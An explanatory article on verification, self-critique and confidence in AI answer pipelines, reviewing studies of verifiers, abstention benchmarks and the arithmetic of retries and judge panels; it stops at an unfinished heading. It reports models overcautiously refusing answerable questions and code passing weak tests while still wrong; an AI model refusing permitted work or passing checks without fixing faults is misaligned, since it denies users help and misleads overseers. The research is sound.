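# How AI systems check and limit their own answers: verification, self-critique and confidence

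## How an AI reasoning pipeline works, and what makes a stage a constraint

An AI system turns a request into a released answer or action through a sequence of steps called a *pipeline*. Early steps read the question, retrieve evidence and compose a candidate answer. Before releasing the answer, the system can also apply verification, self-critique and confidence reporting. In verification, a program, a second model or the model that wrote the answer judges whether the answer is right. In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own answer and usually rewrites it. Confidence reporting attaches an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

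The checks are meant to limit *overreach*, which means stating or doing more than the evidence and the system's ability support. A chatbot usually overreaches by confidently stating something false. AI *agents*, in which a language model selects actions such as running code or making payments, can overreach in ways that nobody can undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives the examples of a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised financial transaction.

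### How a language model produces text

The central part of such a system is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

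A model answers questions by the same procedure. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", it assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text included many questions followed by answers, and a lot about Darwin. The loop has no step that checks the answer against a record of who wrote what.

A model therefore produces an answer just as fluently when it has nothing to base it on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers were well-formed dates because the model had learned the format from countless examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that mentions it. Kalai and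 colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first round of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Readers do not reliably make up for this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers were worse at recognising errors when the answers were more plausible and fluent.

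A check may be more reliable than the answer it checks. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing an answer is harder than classifying a given answer as valid or not, in the sense that producing one implicitly involves classifying each answer the model could give. They prove that a model's error rate in generation is at least roughly twice its error rate in classification, where the classifier is the model itself with a cut-off on the probability it gives each answer. But if the training data never mentioned a person's birthday, the model can classify a proposed date no better than chance. Checking its own answer without looking anything up gives it no new information about the date.

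### One question, six stages

A longer question shows what the stages of a pipeline pass to one another. In *ReAct*, a widely used scheme, a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as web searches, and the results of each action are added to the model's text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a run in which the model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program Apple originally designed the remote to control.

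*Interpretation* turns the user's words, along with any earlier conversation and standing instructions, into a reading of the task. Here the model's first lines of reasoning were about identifying the program, since everything else depended on that. *Retrieval* takes a query and returns text. A search for the remote returned a passage that named Front Row, a media program. A second search, for "Front Row", returned only similar titles, and a third, for "Front Row (software)", returned a description of the program. *Reasoning* uses the question, the reading of it and the retrieved passages to produce a candidate answer, in this case "keyboard function keys".

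The run ended there because the model produced the action that ends a run. Afoud and Wu (2026) object to this design in *VReAct* because one model picks the strategy, selects and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough, while no component outside the loop can reject the result. A pipeline with checks would continue, perhaps as follows.

*Verification* takes the candidate answer, the question and the passages, and returns a verdict. A short program could confirm that the answer is not empty and that its words occur in a retrieved passage, and a further model call could check whether the passage supports it. *Self-critique* takes the candidate and the reasoning behind it, and returns a list of faults, usually with a revised answer. One fault might be that the question asked for a device and function keys are only part of one, and the revised answer might then be "a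 keyboard". *Confidence output* takes the answer and any signals from the earlier stages, such as how many passages agree. It attaches a probability or a caveat, or it withholds the answer, which is called *abstention*. A stated probability is useful to a reader only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Real systems seldom run the six stages once each, in order. In the Apple Remote example, retrieval and reasoning alternated three times. A pipeline may also verify each search result as well as the final answer.

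### What a constraining stage may do

Interpretation, retrieval and reasoning are *generative stages* because each adds material: a reading of the question, evidence, or a candidate answer. A *constraining stage* acts on existing material. It may accept an answer, reject it, qualify it or send it back for more work.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish reasoning, which proposes the next step, from control, which decides whether to commit to that step, verify it, branch, roll back or abstain. In their formal model, a controller keeps a probability for each state the solution might be in and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. They present this as an idealisation; current models do not explicitly make these calculations. Their "control" also covers more than constraint, because branching adds new candidates.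 *MCIv2 Rev4*, a pseudonymous essay on "Mature Constitutional Intelligence" by ultraRealist (2026), explicitly separates generative from constraining stages and claims that checks built into the reasoning are more reliable than a final filter. The essay reports no experiments to support this claim.

A constraint does not produce answers. If a verifier rejects "keyboard function keys", the system has no answer to give until a generative stage produces another. Rejection can increase the number of right answers only if a better candidate already exists or the model can produce one. Otherwise, it replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which is often still an improvement.

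The division is by function, and a single component can fall on both sides of it. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the whole agent as running on a version of one model, Gemini Deep Think. Self-critique mixes the functions within one stage. The model samples the critique token by token, like any other text, and the critique may allege a fault that does not exist. A revision is a new candidate answer and may be wrong where the old one was right.

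A revised answer needs checking as much as the first one did. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an agent in commercial use, describes a verification loop that does this. The system executes an action, observes the result, compares it with the original instruction and corrects any discrepancy. After a correction, it observes the result again. It has to observe the result by a different route from the one that produced it, because the process that created a defect cannot always detect it. For example, a spreadsheet formula may evaluate to something other than what its text suggests, and the system can discover this only by reading the finished workbook afresh.

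*QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that produced circular reasoning when the model writing a proof and the model checking it worked from the same text. The designers therefore split the two roles between separate agents.

### Advice and verdicts

The effect of a check depends on how the system uses its result. Dantas and colleagues separate verification, which determines whether a plan satisfies a rule, from enforcement, which determines what happens when it does not. A check is *advisory* if the system only adds the result to the text that the generating model reads, and the model's next output may or may not reflect it. With a *binding* check, the result goes to ordinary program code outside the model, and that code blocks any answer or action that fails the check.

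Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much this matters. Their agents worked through a procurement plan while a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and mentioned finished ones again. An agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. The researchers kept the task and the model fixed and varied only how the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. The results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, without written reasoning before each turn, were these:

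| What the agent received | Episodes entirely right |
|---|---|
| The transcript of the conversation only | 38% |
| An exact checklist at every turn | 55% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as that a step was already done | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused forbidden orders | 98% |

In one episode, the agent with the checklist replied that the checklist showed the step as done, then ordered the step again. The agent had the correct information, but that information did not control its action. The difference in results between an instruction and a gate depends on the model. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, Zhang and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between the two.

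Afoud and Wu's definition of verification, which they take from software engineering, requires a check to be binding. They count a check as verification only if it meets four conditions.

- Externality: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the answer. This can be ordinary program code, a model call that sees only a restricted input or, preferably, a separate model.
- Authority: a controller enforces the verdict, and the generator does not receive it as advice that it may ignore.
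- Pairing: each verifier inspects one defined object, such as the result of a single step, the plan or the final answer. A rejection then shows where the fault arose.
- Bounded termination: the system allows a finite number of rejections. Once it has used them up it abstains and names the level that failed, and does not fall back on a weaker answer.

Ordinary self-critique is not a constraint in the strict sense, because the same model writes the critique and decides what to do about it. A model's stated confidence is a constraint only if a controller compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. Many researchers use the word "constraint" more loosely, for anything from self-critique to formal proof. The strict definition is useful mainly because it shows what looser checks lack.

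Externality is the easiest of the four conditions to satisfy formally without achieving its purpose. In Afoud and Wu's own pilot, the same model produced the answers and judged them in a separate call. They concede that this met the condition as worded but violated its intent, because the model had the same blind spots in both roles.

They also distinguish between gates, judges and guards. A *gate* is fixed program logic, such as a rule that the answer to a question beginning with "Who" must be a person or an organisation. It needs no model call and always gives the same result for the same input, but it misses any error its rule does not cover. A *judge* is a model call used to answer one question that no gate can, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. A *guard* controls the loop, for example by blocking a search that the agent has already made, and evaluates nothing. Guards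 can still change results considerably, so an experiment that adds gates and guards together, as the *VReAct* pilot did, cannot show which of them helped.

The most familiar binding check is the software test that a programming agent must pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic loop. A program runs the tests for a piece of software. If they fail, it gives the model the error messages and a log of earlier failed attempts, applies the model's fix, and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass, or when the attempts run out and the system escalates the problem. The model generates each fix and the tests constrain it, because no argument from the model can change the test result. A fix can still pass the tests without correcting the underlying fault, so the guide overstates the case when it describes the test runner as impossible to fool.

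Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, lets users write extra instructions for the model or set up *hooks*, commands that the software runs at fixed points "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A hook can pass a decision that needs judgement to a Claude model, so a check that always runs does not have to apply a fixed rule.

A binding verdict takes effect even when it is wrong. A gate like that of Zhang and colleagues can block an action but cannot make the agent take one it has left out, and its refusals are only as reliable as its record of the task. They also tested their conditions on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when it is time to do a task. Showing the agent the record worked at least as well on this test as either instructing it or enforcing the verdict. A smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the transcript alone, because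 the component that recognised the cues was often wrong and the agent could no longer overrule it.

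## Errors of interpretation and retrieval that later checks miss

A check usually compares the answer with the system's reading of the question or the documents it retrieved, so it can miss errors made in those earlier stages. If the system misread the question, a verifier that uses the same reading can accept an answer to the wrong question. It can also accept an outdated answer if it relies on the same out-of-date documents.

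*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a Google Research post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), explains that nine food allergens must appear on labels in the United States, because sesame joined the list in 2023. Suppose a user asks how many there are, and a search returns a page from 2022 that lists eight. The model answers "eight", and a verifier that checks whether the page supports this answer correctly finds that it does. The reasoning has no fault for self-critique to find. If the system bases its confidence on how well the answer matches the source, it will also report high confidence.

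### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In mathematics, experts can judge separately whether an argument is valid and whether it answers the intended question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the agent's verifier marks each solution as complete, in need of fixes, or critically flawed. A reviser repairs solutions that need fixes, and a generator starts again if the flaw is critical. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches its limit on model calls.

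The verifier accepted solutions to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians graded these and could give a clear verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not under the intended meaning | 50 | 25% |
| Correct under the intended meaning | 13 | 6.5% |

The 137 wrong solutions are failures of verification, since the verifier accepted faulty mathematics. The other 63 were technically correct, but about four in five of them answered a question that Erdős did not mean to ask. Even a verifier that caught every mathematical error would have accepted all 63.

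Each of these 50 solutions fits some reading of the problem, but not the intended one. A different reading can make a hard problem easy. Aletheia's verifier received the same problem statement as the generator and ran on the same model, so it had no basis for rejecting the generator's reading.

The proportion is probably higher here than for everyday questions. A problem that has stayed open for decades is usually hard to solve as intended, so a system that attempts hundreds of them will succeed disproportionately often on those it has misread. But Feng and colleagues found that at least eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so the database's "open" label was out of date for them.

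Problem 75 in the database shows how early a misreading can occur. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points, some joined by lines. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colours needed to paint its points so that no two joined points match. The question is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every sufficiently large finite part of it contains a large set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia used a theorem from 2020 to show correctly that such a graph exists. A different internal model proved a stronger version, in which the unjoined points make up at least a quarter of each finite part, though the researchers had to repair one step.

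The researchers then consulted outside experts and learned that the problem as listed was not the one Erdős intended. The database had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper, but in that paper Erdős had left out the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. He had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with two colleagues. The graph in the stronger proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so the proof settles the problem as listed but not as Erdős intended it.

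No check against the listed wording could have revealed this. Formal proof checking would not have helped either, because a proof checker only establishes that a proof is valid for the formal statement it receives. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches what Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues mention a similar flaw in problem 124, which was easier to notice because the solution followed trivially from published work. An unexpectedly easy solution can be a warning sign, but only to someone who knows how hard the problem should be.

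### Questions with something missing or false

Everyday questions can also be ambiguous, leave out a necessary fact or assume something untrue. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by taking questions that leading models answered correctly and altering the question or its documents. One altered question was about a company's "Mars division", which did not exist. Another was about the average income in a city, when the text gave only two people's salaries. The models could either answer or refuse with a code for the reason, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code was right.

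Among more than 30 models, the best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. Larger models and longer reasoning did no better. The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it gave the right reason only about half the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The reason matters because it determines what the system should do next. The system may need to search again if a fact is missing, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

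A model may also notice the problem and answer anyway. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) includes a question that confused Isaac Newton with the subject of a clue about a pop hit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to recognise the mismatch, but then produced another 15,248 tokens and connected Newton to the singer Olivia Newton-John.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models problems that lacked a necessary premise, and measured separately how often the models noticed and how often they abstained. A second model read the reasoning to determine whether the first had noticed. The leading models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such problems. Training on similar problems raised the abstention rate of one open model, Qwen3-30B, from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, it noticed the missing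 premise in 77.8% of cases, so in about one case in seven it noticed and still gave an answer.

Models also tend to answer medical questions when they should abstain. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), even the better models abstained in fewer than 40% of cases with missing clinical information, although "insufficient information" was one of the options. When the researchers removed the correct answer from the list, most models picked one of the remaining answers.

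### Documents that do not settle the question

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) supplies a model with documents from outside its training data. The simplest RAG systems search once and then answer. In *SoK*, a survey of RAG systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that this search depends entirely on the user's first wording, and that the model cannot pause to request missing information.

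A search may fail without any sign of failure. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) explain in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a semantic search, which looks for passages of similar meaning, always returns its closest matches, and these can look convincing even if the answer is nowhere in the collection. Their example is the question "When was Parasite's director born?". One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions that the film won an award in 2019. Both are relevant and one contains a year, but neither gives his date of birth.

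In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this distinction into a test. They call documents *sufficient* if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while running. But documents that contain a false answer also count as sufficient, so the 2022 allergen page would pass.

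The researchers labelled 115 difficult question-document pairs by hand and found the documents insufficient in 52. The first three columns of figures show what five models did with those 52. The last column gives the models' error rates when the documents were sufficient.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with sufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
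| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very reliable with sufficient documents but gave wrong answers more than ten times as often without them. GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. With 52 questions, one answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

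Joren and colleagues also compared models with and without documents on three larger question sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that being given any material may make a model more confident. But part of the fall is desirable, since retrieval is meant to let a model answer more questions. Gemini's 100% comes from a set of questions about recent facts, and for 77.4% of those, the documents contained enough information to answer.

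Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, also report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of the documents, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the documents were insufficient, which may have been harder anyway.

### Results on newer models

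*DeclineCraft* (2026) later reported the reverse of what Joren and colleagues found: documents made models more cautious. Its test includes questions that a model should not be able to answer from either its training or the documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of these without retrieval and 71.3% after one search. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini went from 43.0% to 70.3%. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference between the two findings. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash tries to answer almost everything, so retrieval could hardly make it abstain less. The test also counts only questions that the model should decline, so it leaves out cases where a model rightly stops abstaining once it has documents.

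When given documents, the newer models still answered about three in ten of these questions when they should have declined. When they could search repeatedly, correct abstention fell to 66.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52.7% for GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 73.9% to 76.9%. More searching finds more useful evidence, but also more passages that are close enough to suggest an answer.

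The type of search also affects how often an agent gives a wrong answer when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the passages that supported the answers, then let agents search what remained. An agent that used a conventional mix of search methods refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.8% of the time. An agent that searched for exact combinations of words refused 82.8% of the time and was wrong 8.3% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that an exact search can return nothing, and several empty results are a sign that the evidence may be absent.

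Small models remain much weaker at declining to answer when the documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unanswerable questions.

Misleading documents can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models that reliably abstained when evidence was absent answered in up to 74% of cases when given a fluent but false passage. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted false name. An instruction to abstain when evidence is missing does not apply here, because the false passage appears to supply that evidence.

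### Asking the user and restating the question

When a system may have misread a question, the most direct remedy is to ask the user what they meant, because no internal check has that information. This works only if the system recognises that it needs to ask. Gu and colleagues counted a reply that further premises were required as an abstention, so their abstention rates of 18.6% to 41.4% are also a rough upper limit on how often those models would have asked for the missing premises.

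One remedy is to train models to judge whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop immediately if it is not. In one study, models trained this way abstained almost every time they noticed missing information. Instead of stopping, a model could also ask the user a question. This approach cannot help when the model fails to notice the gap, or when the problem's wording is complete but wrong, as in Erdős problem 75.

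Asking for clarification also requires someone who can answer. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't explain what he meant, and a user who has left an agent to work overnight may not reply until morning. Too many questions also burden users, and a model as cautious as GPT-4o was in *RefusalBench* would interrupt them constantly. Sometimes the system can avoid asking by answering every likely reading. Joren and colleagues give the example of the question "What sport does Mia play?", with documents about a Mia in New York who plays basketball and a Mia in California who plays volleyball. A reply that covers both is short and lets the user choose.

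Another possible remedy is to have a second model restate the task from the user's original words, without seeing the first model's reading. The system compares the two versions and investigates any difference before it starts work. This should catch slips such as a dropped condition or a misread date. It is less likely to catch a misreading that both models are prone to make, and it cannot repair a fault in the original wording. For problem 75, faithful restatements of the database entry would all have agreed, so catching the error would also have required a second source, such as the 1982 paper.

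### Checking the evidence before answering

Rashtchian and Juan recommend checking, before the model answers, whether the retrieved documents are sufficient. Joren and colleagues had already shown that a model can judge this fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 examples.

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues paired each sufficient set of passages with an insufficient set as similar as they could make it, so that a model could not succeed by counting shared words. They then measured how often a method ranked the sufficient set higher, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4%. RINSE, a scorer built by Chen's team, reached 83.7% using much smaller models. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages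 as sufficient when it reads them together.

Results for RINSE, which sees only the question and the passages, also support making this check before an answer exists. On questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised, RINSE scored 77.3%, while four methods that judged a generated answer scored between 50.3% and 52.0%. Those four did poorly because they relied on output from the small model that produced the answers, which remained confident without support from the passages.

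A scorer that ranks pairs well can still be a poor gate. When Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the 12 open models, the share of insufficient-evidence questions that were answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient-evidence questions that were answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If four in five questions had sufficient evidence, the gate would block about 25 unsupported answers and about 62 supported ones per 1,000 questions.

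A gate that blocks answers for lack of evidence also blocks some correct ones. On the larger question sets of Joren and colleagues, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents, because they already knew a missing fact, pieced the answer together from a partial clue or guessed well. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Compared with confidence alone, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% on one question set, but made no difference on another.

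Caution can also lead a model to decline questions it should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

A single judgment of whether the documents are sufficient is also too coarse for a question with several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the documents only partly cover, where a system should answer some parts and abstain on others. The system invents the missing answers if it treats the documents as sufficient, and withholds answers it could have given if it treats them as insufficient.

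## How much a check can improve accuracy: the arithmetic

A gate such as RINSE can block more supported answers than unsupported ones, even though it ranks evidence well. This is because a check's effect on accuracy depends on how often it rejects right answers, how often it accepts wrong ones, and what share of the answers it receives are already right.

### Filtering out wrong answers

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right. A verifier accepts a share *T* of the right answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones. *F* is its *false acceptance rate*. Its *false rejection rate*, the share of right answers it turns away, is 1 − *T*. The system releases what the verifier accepts and abstains on the rest, which gives two formulas:

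- *Coverage*, the share of requests that the system answers, is *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*.
- Accuracy among the released answers is *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

Suppose a verifier with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 checks a model's answers to 1,000 questions. If the model gets half of them right, the verifier accepts 450 of the 500 right answers and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so the system answers 60% of the questions with 75% accuracy. If the model gets only a tenth right, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so the system answers 36% of the questions with 25% accuracy.

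The calculation is simpler in odds. The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *T*/*F*, which is three here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. For the weaker model, raising *T* to 1 would lift accuracy only from 25% to 27%, while halving *F* would lift it to 40%. A *sound verifier*, such as a proof checker, never accepts an answer that breaks the rules it checks. Its *F* is zero, so every released answer satisfies those rules however weak the model is, and a low *T* reduces only coverage.

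*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, calls this improvement *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy among accepted answers minus the model's accuracy without the verifier. The gain is 25 points in the first example and 15 in the second. With this verifier, it peaks at about 27 points, when the model gets 37% of answers right. It falls to about 3 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, because there are few errors to remove.

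Verifier gain doesn't count the questions that the system stops answering. A filter never adds a right answer, so the share of all requests that get one falls from *a* to *aT*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of issues from real software projects. An agent that made one attempt at each issue resolved 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% after a language model filtered its fixes. Such a filter is worthwhile only if avoiding bad fixes matters more than losing good ones.

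### Retrying until an answer passes

To regain coverage, the system can ask the model to try again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of being right and that *T* and *F* stay the same. An answer that passes on the tenth attempt is then exactly as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Iyengar's formula for the chance of releasing a right answer within *N* attempts is the accuracy among accepted answers multiplied by 1 − (1 − *c*)ᴺ, where *c* is the coverage of a single attempt. For the model that gets a tenth of answers right, the results are:

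| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% | 41% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 25% | 74% | 1% |

Retrying turns abstentions into answers, in a fixed ratio of three wrong to one right. As retries increase, the share of questions answered correctly approaches but cannot exceed 25%. Only a better model or a verifier with a higher *T*/*F* can raise this limit.

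Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes retrying less useful. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

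Late attempts are also less trustworthy, since a question that has already taken several attempts is probably hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modelled this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A generated program is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

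With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. After one rejection, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard, and a program that passes is right only 58% of the time on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts required no time or compute.

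The same researchers tested the ceiling on real programs. Their verifier was the ordinary tests for HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, and they used much larger sets of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

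Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made, because their programs that passed the tests were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The gap between weak and strong models came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the maximum accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

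Weak models do badly here partly because fewer of their programs are right to begin with. But the false acceptance rate can be higher for stronger models. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure *T* and *F* again.

### Checking every step

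A model can also check each step of its reasoning as it goes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) proves when this helps in a simplified problem. The problem takes *n* steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Each step is right with probability *μ*, so accuracy without checking is *μ*ⁿ. With checking, the model judges each step and replaces any it rejects, with no limit on attempts.

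The filter formula then applies to every step, and accuracy becomes (*μT* / (*μT* + (1 − *μ*)*F*))ⁿ. This is higher than *μ*ⁿ exactly when *T* is greater than *F*, or equivalently, when the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 1. Random guessing accepts right and wrong steps equally often, so checking raises accuracy as long as the model judges its steps better than chance.

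Small improvements compound over many steps. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy without a check is 35%. A check with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 raises the accuracy of each accepted step to 96.4% and overall accuracy to 70%. By the paper's formula, reaching a right answer takes about 12 steps on average, including rejected ones.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a reliable result. In this example, three answers in ten are still wrong. The theorem assumes that the model is as likely to get a step right on a later attempt as on the first. If a rejection is a sign that the model cannot do the step, the limit on false rejections becomes stricter. False rejections also matter more when the number of attempts is limited, because each one uses up an attempt.

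Yu and colleagues tested the idea on models with only 1 to 16 million parameters, which they trained to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. On hard problems of the kind used in training, checking improved the larger models but not reliably the smallest ones. A high false rejection rate badly hurt the smallest model at multiplication. We can't tell from the theorem whether a large language model judges its own reasoning better than chance, so that has to be tested by experiment.

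### Adding a second check

In the earlier example, the model gets a tenth of its answers right, and the verifier accepted 90 right answers and 270 wrong ones. A second verifier with the same *T* and *F* could then check these 360. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it accepts 81 of the right answers and 81 of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 25% to 50%. If it makes exactly the same errors, it accepts all 360 and accuracy stays at 25%.

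Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two verifiers both accept a wrong answer. If each has false acceptance rate *F*, the probability is *F*² + *ρF*(1 − *F*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

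The researchers measured *ρ* for 15 open models on statements that were either true or false. They judged each statement with a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If wrongful rejections overlap to the same degree, the worked example comes out as follows:

| Errors of the two verifiers | Accuracy | Coverage |
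|---|---|---|
| Identical | 25% | 36% |
| Correlation 0.36 (same family) | 36% | 23% |
| Correlation 0.26 (different families) | 39% | 21% |
| Independent | 50% | 16% |

A second check is therefore useful even when it shares some of the first one's errors. The second verifier's accuracy matters more than its model family, and choosing one from another family adds little. Gorbett and colleagues found that two verifiers from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another type of classifier, the same-family pairs did slightly better.

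Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models voted on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the overlap may not shrink as models improve.

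Adding votes can make a check accept more wrong answers if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared a single call to a judge, chosen at random from eight language models, with the majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two, *T*/*F*, fell slightly, so the extra calls didn't help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls increased the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

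### Revising an answer

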